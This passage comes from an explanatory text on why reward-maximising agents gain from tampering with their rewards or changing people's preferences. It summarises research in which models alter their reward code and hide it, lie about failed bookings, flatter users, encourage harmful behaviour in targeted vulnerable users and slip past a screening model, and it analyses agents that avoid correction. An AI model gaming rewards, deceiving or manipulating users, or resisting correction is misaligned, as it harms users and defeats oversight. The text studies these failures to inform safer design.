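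The test can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow in the graph means only that an effect is possible. The patient's standards might be so firm that no message changes them, or she might give every week the top rating. In either case the graph would look the same, but the app would gain nothing by trying to change her standards. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) therefore calls a graph "compatible with" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one model that fits the graph.

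Even ruling out an incentive requires a correct graph. If a designer wrongly assumes that the app's messages cannot change the patient's standards and leaves out the arrow from messages to standards, the app passes the test but still has the incentive.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is +1 for every diamond there and −1 for every rock. By mistake, they installed a reward function with the signs reversed. A user on one square corrects the function if the agent visits. Two other squares are switches that each flip one of the signs.

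Suppose the agent can bring one diamond and two rocks to the goal area. It gets the most reward by switching both signs to plus and bringing in all three objects, which gives a reward of 3 per step. The result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 per step under the intended reward function.

The problematic path in the diagram runs from the agent's action, through the next reward function, to the next reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward only by moving the rocks and diamonds.

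### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy is for the agent to imagine future states and score them with the reward function it has when it chooses. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this for programs that can rewrite their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. Changes to the future reward function then don't affect the reward the agent is maximising, so it gains nothing directly by flipping a sign in that function.

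However, the agent's later choices will follow whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that plans for this can still use today's action to influence tomorrow's reward function, and through it tomorrow's action and the states that today's function will score. It gains by keeping its present function, so it avoids both the user and the switches and goes on collecting rocks. With two rocks in the goal area, it scores 2 per step by its own function and −2 by the intended one. In this example, the remedy leads to a worse result than tampering did, because it makes the agent protect the designers' mistake.

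A variant of the remedy has the agent plan as if it would follow today's reward function forever, although it will not. This also removes the arrow from tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's action, so the agent has no reason to avoid correction. In the example, it passes the user, receives the corrected function and collects the diamond, for an intended reward of 1 per step. But it has no reason to seek correction either, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user had been standing out of its way. It also would not protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the variants depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

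Both variants require the reward function to be private, meaning it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. A program on a server may roughly meet this condition, but a person doesn't, because she acts on her own standards. If the patient's app judges everything by her present standard of 4, frightening her is worth 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 and coaching her is worth 5. The app no longer gains by lowering her expectations, but it now gains by raising them, because she then works harder towards a result her old standard rates highly. An objective that always uses the principal's initial preferences can therefore still reward an agent for changing them.

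Using today's reward function also does not stop the agent from giving that function false information. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The reward for the patient's app would then depend on its best estimate of the state of her shoulder, so a flattering graph would not help it. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that the function interprets incorrectly.

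### Learning about a target the agent cannot influence

Another approach treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this approach can go wrong if the agent influences what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child can earn a reward of 10 if its goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if its goal is to become a doctor. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable, because the agent's policy affects which reward function it can expect to learn.

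A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because this earns 10 − 1 = 9 as a would-be banker, whereas asking the father earns 1 as a would-be doctor. But asking the father would have been better by the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and by the doctor's (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

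Preventing the agent from shifting the average reward function is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

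Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but cannot change. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

An app can rig the process without telling the patient anything false. The patient who discounts hyperbolically preferred recovery to a video game the day before the choice, but she preferred the game when it was one step away. If her app adopts whichever goal she names, it can determine its own goal by choosing when to ask her.

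Designers can make any such process uninfluenceable by having the agent predict what the principal would have said if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, instead of learning from what she says. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to maximising the reward that someone would have written in an envelope had the agent never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

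An experiment tested this in a grid with a mother, a father, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard, while the counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given. The table shows how well each agent's best policy did when judged by the mother's answer.

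| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| either answer, equally likely for each parent | asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary agent already knows what both parents would say, but until it asks, it gives each reward function half weight. The money is therefore worth 4.9 to it after subtracting the penalty for the step. An app that earned more reward while uncertain about a patient's wishes would have the same reason not to ask.

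With an uninfluenceable process, the diagram has no path from the agent's actions to the reward function. The agent can still influence the feedback, but the feedback affects its reward only through what the agent later decides to do. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is then to make it more informative. Designers often want this, but it could also lead an agent to question someone forcefully.

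These methods can also lead an agent to ignore what the principal tells it. An agent that learns directly about her wishes needs a model of how her feedback relates to them, and if the designers get that model wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction. The counterfactual agent doesn't need such a model, but it may disregard a change of mind that would not have happened under the harmless policy. For example, if the app told the patient about a better treatment and she came to prefer it, the app might keep working towards the old one.

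Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that designers can replace that process if it causes trouble. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the principal

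The remedies so far work only if there is a reward function worth keeping or learning. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world for which nobody may be able to write a good reward, such as a person's political views. They call a part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. They remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part instead of trying to define good values for it.

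A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action. Write a for the action, ā for the default, Z for the delicate part and U for the agent's total reward. The agent then maximises

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under ā, while everything else responds to a. This cuts the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the parts of the world they affect. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the general idea with a lawn sprinkler that usually depends on the season. If someone sets it by hand, the season no longer affects it, so its arrow disappears. A path-specific objective does this only in the agent's calculation, and the agent's actions can still change the real Z.

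Suppose the patient's standard is the delicate part and the default is to send no message. The app then calculates both her progress and her rating as if her standard stayed at 4. Coaching her is worth 5, while lowering her expectations and frightening her are each worth 5 + 2 − 4 = 3, the same as doing nothing, so the app coaches her. The extra work that her fear would produce no longer counts, so this method also removes the gain from frightening her, which judging by today's standard leaves in place.

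Designers have to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for the part's natural change, or freezing it at its present value. They show that several older remedies are versions of this method. For example, judging by today's reward function freezes that function, and counterfactual learning simulates a trusted policy. The reward-tampering versions of both also assume that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the world.

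Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 by taking the long route and 10 by taking the short one, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person would stay on the route even if pushed, so it goes the long way. But if it pushes them in by accident, it then takes the short route, because it responds to where the person actually is. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes without trying to cause them.

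An agent with no incentive to change the principal may still change her. Suppose the app could set a punishing programme that would raise her progress to 5 even with her standard at 4, but leave her permanently dissatisfied with herself. Under the path-specific objective, this programme scores 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, so the app prefers it to coaching. Her dissatisfaction does not affect the score.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not under random handling. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

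Their simulation of a content recommender was not stable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the researchers assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the system chose articles at random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, so it narrows their tastes even if it is not rewarded for that.

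For more than one step, the method also requires the designer to know how the patient would have responded to a message if it had affected her progress but not her standard. No trial can reveal this, though designers can calculate it in a simulation or approximate it under further assumptions. For a real person, they also need a way to observe her standards and a causal model of how those standards develop.

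Choosing what to treat as delicate is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. If the designers of the patient's app treated γ_P as delicate, the app would have no incentive to make her impatient, but it would also have no incentive to help her start exercising by raising γ_P.

### What experiments have found

The remedies above address what an agent would gain if it maximised its reward. Experiments have examined whether training makes language models pursue reward in this way. In the experiments described here, the reward comes from a program or a system that the models read about, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that change people.

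In the best-known early experiment on reward tampering in language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that had learned only to be helpful. They trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattering a user's political views and progressing to falsifying a checklist of its own work. They then tested it on a new task where it could alter the program that calculated its reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those 45 it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

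The experiment showed that training on milder behaviour can lead to tampering, but the researchers had deliberately built tasks that rewarded gaming. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Two of them covered reward hacking and provided evidence that gaming can generalise to direct tampering. The review rated the case that models have this property "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. Tampering was rare in these studies, and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

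Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of small grids like the one with rocks and diamonds, without explaining the goal. They compared the reward each model observed with a hidden score for the intended task. In one grid, the agent waters tomatoes and can tamper with its observations. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4 on this grid. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both.

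These gaps are consistent with input tampering, but the models may not have understood what they were doing. In a grid that tests whether an agent resists being shut down, another version of Qwen3 earned an excellent hidden score because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect. Training smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward widened the gap between the observed and hidden rewards.

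A trained model can also earn high reward without representing reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" more narrowly, for a model that bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one then behave the same way.

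To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish the task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training.

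| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. But the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Most of the gap came from the other copy, which became far more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's honesty therefore seems to have depended heavily on what it believed about its grader.

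Explicitly training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

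A reward-seeking model can try to please a grader without tampering with it. But such a model is closer to the reward-maximising agent in the diagrams, and more feedback may not correct it. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training might change only what the model believes the grader rewards. If the patient were the grader, her complaints could teach a reward-seeking app which behaviour she penalises without stopping it from pursuing her ratings.

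## When maximising reward pays for changing preferences

In the previous section, the patient's app earned a better rating in the same week that it lowered her expectations. Often, though, trying to change what someone wants annoys them at first and raises the agent's reward only later, so whether the agent gains depends on how far ahead it plans. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using an MDP in which the principal's reward function can change.

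### A reward function that can change

A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a list of five things ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of the agent's actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the principal can be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together,

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

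so an action can change the world, the principal or both. The model has no discount factor. The agent adds up rewards over a horizon of H steps, and every step counts equally.

In one cognitive state the principal may value a step at −100, and in another she may value the same step at 100. The designer therefore has to choose whose evaluation counts. The simplest choice is to evaluate each step t by the cognitive state θₜ that the principal is in at the time, so that the agent maximises

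Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

Carroll and colleagues call this "real-time reward". They argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning maximise something close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A designer could turn the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP by making θ part of the state, but would still have to choose whose evaluation counts in the new reward function.

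To say that an agent has influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. The baseline is the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The principal's cognitive state may still change under this policy, since people's tastes change without any help from software. A policy π influences the principal if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state can take:

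P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes how the principal's preferences would otherwise have developed. This includes side effects that do not benefit the agent, such as the lasting dissatisfaction that the punishing exercise programme caused in the previous section. The control incentives that designers identify from causal influence diagrams exclude such side effects.

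The definition depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. A news feed, for instance, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one example, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his usual self at the next step. His two reward functions are:

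| | Agent shows conspiracy theories | Agent leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as his usual self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts as his usual self. Leaving him alone for H steps earns the agent 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 once and then earns 100 each time, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). The totals are:

- over one step: 10 for leaving him alone, −100 for influencing him
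- over two steps: 20 and 0
- over three steps: 30 and 100
- over ten steps: 100 and 800

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy is to influence Bob at every step. The high rewards Bob gives after the first step are enough to lead the agent to this policy, even if it has no particular preference for conspiracy theories.

One objection to these sums is that they treat 100 points from one Bob as cancelling −100 points from the other. Bob's usual self might say that −100 is far too small a penalty, because the first push leads to many more steps that he would hate, and that the penalty should grow with the horizon. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could demand a larger reward for the same reason, and each could keep raising his number indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that the comparison is valid, but training an agent on clicks builds it in, because a click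 adds the same amount to the agent's reward whichever Bob is clicking.

### When a long enough horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a whole class of DR-MDPs. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The DR-MDP is finite, and every action has a certain result.
- The principal has two possible reward functions and starts with the original one.
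- An action in some state that the agent can reach switches her to the other reward function, and nothing can switch her back.
- After the switch, some policy earns more per step in the long run than any policy can earn without the switch.

Under these conditions, an agent that maximises real-time reward has an influence incentive whenever its horizon is long enough.

For example, suppose that coaching the patient earns her app a rating of 5 every week. If the app permanently lowers her expectations instead, she is upset and rates it 0 in the first week, then 6 every week afterwards. Over H weeks, coaching earns 5H and lowering her expectations earns 6(H − 1). Over six weeks both plans earn 30, so there is no influence incentive, because an optimal policy can leave her expectations alone. From seven weeks on, lowering her expectations earns more, so the incentive exists. If the later ratings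 were only 5.1, it would exist only from 52 weeks on. Any lasting increase in ratings, however small, creates the incentive if the horizon is long enough, but a smaller increase requires a longer horizon.

The proof uses the same idea. Reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so the agent can lose only a fixed amount of reward on the way. In a finite deterministic system, any fixed policy eventually enters a loop, so its average reward per step settles to a constant. After the switch, the influencing policy earns more per step than every policy that avoids the switch, by an average of more than some amount ε. Over h steps this lead grows roughly as εh and eventually exceeds the initial loss. There are only finitely many fixed policies, so the influencing policy beats all those that avoid the switch at a single, long enough horizon.

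This proof leaves a small gap, since the best policy for a limited horizon can depend on how many steps remain, and the number of such policies grows with the horizon. The theorem still holds, because any route that avoids the switch consists of loops plus fewer leftover steps than there are states. No such loop can beat the best long-run average available without the switch, and the leftover steps can add at most a fixed amount, which the growing lead also eventually exceeds.

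The conditions exclude many realistic cases. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's example because he recovers when the agent leaves him alone, but influencing him still increases the agent's reward because the agent can keep doing it. Lowering the patient's expectations would give the app no long-run advantage if she then lost interest and stopped rating it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't discount future reward. With a discount factor γ_A and no limit on the horizon, the app would lose 5 in the first week and gain 1 in each later week, so influence would increase its total discounted reward only if γ_A/(1 − γ_A) exceeded 5, which requires γ_A above about 0.83. If the later ratings were 5.1, γ_A would have to be above about 0.98. An impatient agent behaves much like one with a short horizon, as in Oberman's model of reliance.

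### Why a short horizon is no cure

Keeping the horizon short, as the theorem might suggest, does not remove every incentive for harmful influence, because some kinds of influence raise reward immediately and do their damage later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a reader today and makes her trust the feed less tomorrow.

Suppose an agent choosing articles for a feed gets a reward of 2 for showing an ordinary article to a reader who trusts the feed, and 3 for showing her clickbait. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, after which an ordinary article earns 1 and clickbait earns 0. An agent that maximises only its next reward shows her clickbait on the first visit and ordinary articles after that, earning 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 over ten visits. Showing only ordinary articles would have earned 20.

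An agent that looks two steps ahead shows an ordinary article today, because an ordinary article followed by clickbait is worth 5 and the reverse order is worth 4. If it makes a new two-step plan at every visit, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. But if it knows that the reader's tenth visit is her last, it shows her clickbait then, because there are no later visits for the clickbait to affect. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on whether its horizon is a fixed end date or moves forward with each visit.

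Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. Their analysis reconciles earlier papers that had disagreed about whether longer horizons make influence more likely or less. They find that the horizon matters in three ways:

- **What the agent can do.** An agent with a horizon shorter than ten steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps to carry out.
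- **Whether influence repays its cost.** Bob is worth influencing only if the agent has time to collect the later rewards.
- **Whether the agent takes late costs into account.** A reader's loss of trust matters only to an agent that looks far enough ahead.

All three can apply to the same kind of influence. In one of their examples, leaving the principal alone gives the agent a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. With a horizon of one step, the agent cannot change her reward function. With two to five steps it can, but it earns more in total by leaving her alone. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and leaving her alone is better again from 16 steps on. A designer who tested this agent only at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would therefore not see it influence her.

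They also construct an artificial case in which influence is best at every odd horizon but no even one. In practice, an agent usually has several ways to influence people, and no single horizon is safe for all of them. For example, lengthening a recommender's horizon might remove the incentive to use clickbait but also give the recommender time to learn how to make people addicted.

### Holding on to the principal's first preferences

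Another apparent remedy is to judge every step by the principal's initial reward function, R_θ₀, so that later changes in her preferences can't directly raise the agent's score. But in the previous section, an app that judged progress by the patient's original standard still gained by frightening her into working harder. Carroll and colleagues identify two further problems.

Maximising the principal's initial reward function can entrench the preferences he starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts work, that function will always favour showing him more conspiracy theories. If he later recovers by chance and no longer wants to see them, the agent's best policy is to ignore his new wishes and make him a conspiracy theorist again. Asking him for his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the agent has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he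 will ask for more conspiracy theories.

Standard methods could produce this result in a real system. Designers might learn a model of a user's current preferences, then train a therapy chatbot to satisfy that model over long conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers build the model, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would have questioned them later without the chatbot.

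The objective can also require the agent to change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never starts. His assistant can motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although this replaces his ambition with an aversion. Every further step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The assistant's policy would be the same if each step were worth −10,000, because his new preferences are not part of the objective.

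In this example, real-time reward gives the more appealing answer because an agent that maximises it leaves Derek alone, whereas in Bob's case it was better to judge by his original preferences. The example also shows that the agent needn't gain anything from changing someone's preferences. Derek's change as a by-product of the life he originally wanted, so it is hard for a designer to remove the influence without also removing the help.

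### Preferences, beliefs and ratings

The formal model doesn't distinguish a changed preference from a changed belief or mood. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person's feedback at the time, so it also reflects beliefs, biases and passing emotions. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because she has just eaten might therefore count as having a new reward function. They find this odd and would prefer to model beliefs and appetite separately, but they doubt that anyone can separate all these influences in practice.

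The distinction matters, however, for interpreting experiments. Suppose a patient's rating of an app rises from 5 to 6. She may now want less from her recovery, she may wrongly believe that her progress is normal, or she may want and believe what she did before and simply enjoy the compliments. All three raise the app's reward, but only the first is a change of preferences in the ordinary sense, and experiments have mostly measured something else.

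### A recommender that moved its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of preferences themselves changing, using simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and content that pointed the same way engaged the user more. At each of ten steps, a user picked an item from a list and then adjusted her taste, partly towards tastes she expected the recommender to satisfy easily. This rule comes from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences.

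All users started near 130° on the circle. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two other parts of the circle, around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement from anyone who moved there. They then trained recommenders to maximise either immediate or long-run engagement. They scored the chosen content by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them content at random. The random recommender approximates an inaction policy.

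| Recommender trained for | Score by tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| long-run engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. It did so by gathering users in one part of the circle, where they liked content that would have had no net value to them under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the other two scores to the objective largely prevented the shift, but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%.

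A real company cannot see its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users saw and chose. Recommenders trained with this model and the added scores did almost as well as those trained on the true simulation. But the model overestimated how well the recommender that maximised only long-run engagement served users' initial tastes, giving it a score of 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a designer could use them to tell which one was worse, but not how bad it was.

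This is good evidence that ordinary training can lead a recommender to find and exploit an incentive to influence people's tastes. The researchers assumed the rule for how tastes change, so the result is no evidence of how easily they change in real people. They also say they chose a set-up in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and that this won't be true of every real setting.

### Language models trained on approval

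Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to chatbots. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

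Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned different tactics in each of four settings:

- When users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which greatly increased how often they tried it.
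- When users revealed a political opinion, it agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded these tactics, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users in the first setting reward good advice and only a small minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else properly.

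To simplify, suppose each user gives 1 for the reply they like and 0 for the other. Encouraging everyone earns 0.02 on average, advising everyone earns 0.98, and telling the two groups apart to give each the reply it likes earns 1. Targeting adds only 0.02 to the average compared with advising everyone, but the objective doesn't penalise it. Because the difference is so small, a developer who watches the average rating would hardly see the harm.

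The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen out conversations with harmful replies before each round often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. There, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the screening model was less likely to detect. Scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often did not change after training, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

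But Williams and colleagues didn't demonstrate an incentive to change preferences. In the setting with the 2% minority, the conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot couldn't benefit from any later change in the user. It learned to exploit what some users already wanted. In the booking setting, it gave users false beliefs. The setting with undecided users comes closest to Bob's example, because the user acts on the advice, enjoys the result and then rates the chatbot more highly. But the researchers call that setting unrealistic, and they didn't measure whether it changed what users wanted.

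The experiment doesn't test the horizon theorem either. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too weak to exploit longer horizons.

Williams and colleagues did not test real people, but they point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which training on real evaluators' judgements led language models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are probably harder to exploit individually than chatbot users, because a model usually has no information about its evaluator but may have a great deal about its user.

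### The flattering update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

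OpenAI's explanation is close to the mechanism in the simulations. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the update's changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, adds that the company's tests before release missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial comparison rated it well, which persuaded the company to release it.

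OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, so the episode resembles the clickbait example. People approved of individual replies and then complained about the model as a whole. A developer could respond by rewarding lasting satisfaction instead of immediate approval. That would discourage tactics that people soon come to resent, but it would also reward changes to users that take longer to raise satisfaction and draw no complaints because the users have come to approve of them.

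The episode is better evidence about ratings than about preferences. Users evidently gave flattering replies more approval, and OpenAI released the model despite having strong reasons to avoid the problem. OpenAI's description suggests that the model could affect users' emotions and decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted different things after the model was withdrawn.

### What newer studies measure

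Research from 2026 added real users but has the same limitation. The studies of reliance by Sharma, Jones, Greubel and their colleagues measured ratings, beliefs and choices from single conversations. Someone who picks the worse of two funds because a chatbot recommended it probably still wants a good return, so the choice alone doesn't show that their preferences changed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should focus on governing how a person's preferences change over time. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. An agent can change one layer without changing the others. For example, a recommender that gets someone to watch more football has changed what she wants this evening, but not necessarily what she values.

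They also review psychological research that makes the layers harder to separate. After people choose between two things, they often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An agent that persuades an undecided person to act by changing her beliefs might therefore also change what she wants. Asking people about their preferences can shape their answers too, so comparing the same person before and after using an agent isn't enough to show that the agent changed her preferences.

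Researchers could separate the possibilities with a control group. Suppose one group of patients uses an app that lowers expectations and another group has no app. After several months, the researchers take the app away, show both groups accurate figures for what patients usually achieve, and ask how satisfied they would be with a given amount of progress. If the app's users now answer like the control group, the app had changed their beliefs and the figures corrected them. If they are still more easily satisfied, and would also give up less time or money for a stronger shoulder, the app has changed what they want. If the two groups agree on all of this, but the app's users had rated it highly even though its advice made them worse off, the app had only learned how to get good ratings.

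## Whose preferences and which discount rate should judge the result

Even if researchers established that an app had lastingly changed a patient's discount factor, they would still have to decide whether the change was good for her. When she is four steps from recovery, with a burden of 1 per step and a recovery worth 10, exercising is worth −1.25 to her at γ_P = 0.5 and 1.14 at γ_P = 0.8. Stopping is worth 0 at either. If the app raises γ_P to 0.8, she exercises, recovers and thinks it was worth it. If the app leaves it at 0.5, she stops, which is the right choice by the standard she then holds.

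### Why her approval afterwards settles little

It is tempting to justify the app by pointing to the satisfied patient. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. Before the app acts, stopping is better by her own standard (0 against −1.25).
2. Afterwards, exercising is better by her own standard (1.14 against 0).
3. The app changed only her standard. The sessions, the recovery and her information are the same as before.
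4. If she plans well, any change to her standard that alters her behaviour will also make her prefer the new behaviour, whether or not it is good for her.
5. Approval that would follow in either case is no evidence that the change was good for her.

The viewing app from an earlier section illustrates the fourth step. It lowers the patient's γ_P from 0.5 to 0.3 so that she watches videos instead of exercising, and as long as her γ_P stays at 0.3, she thinks this is the right choice. The two apps push the patient in opposite directions, but she ends up satisfied in both cases.

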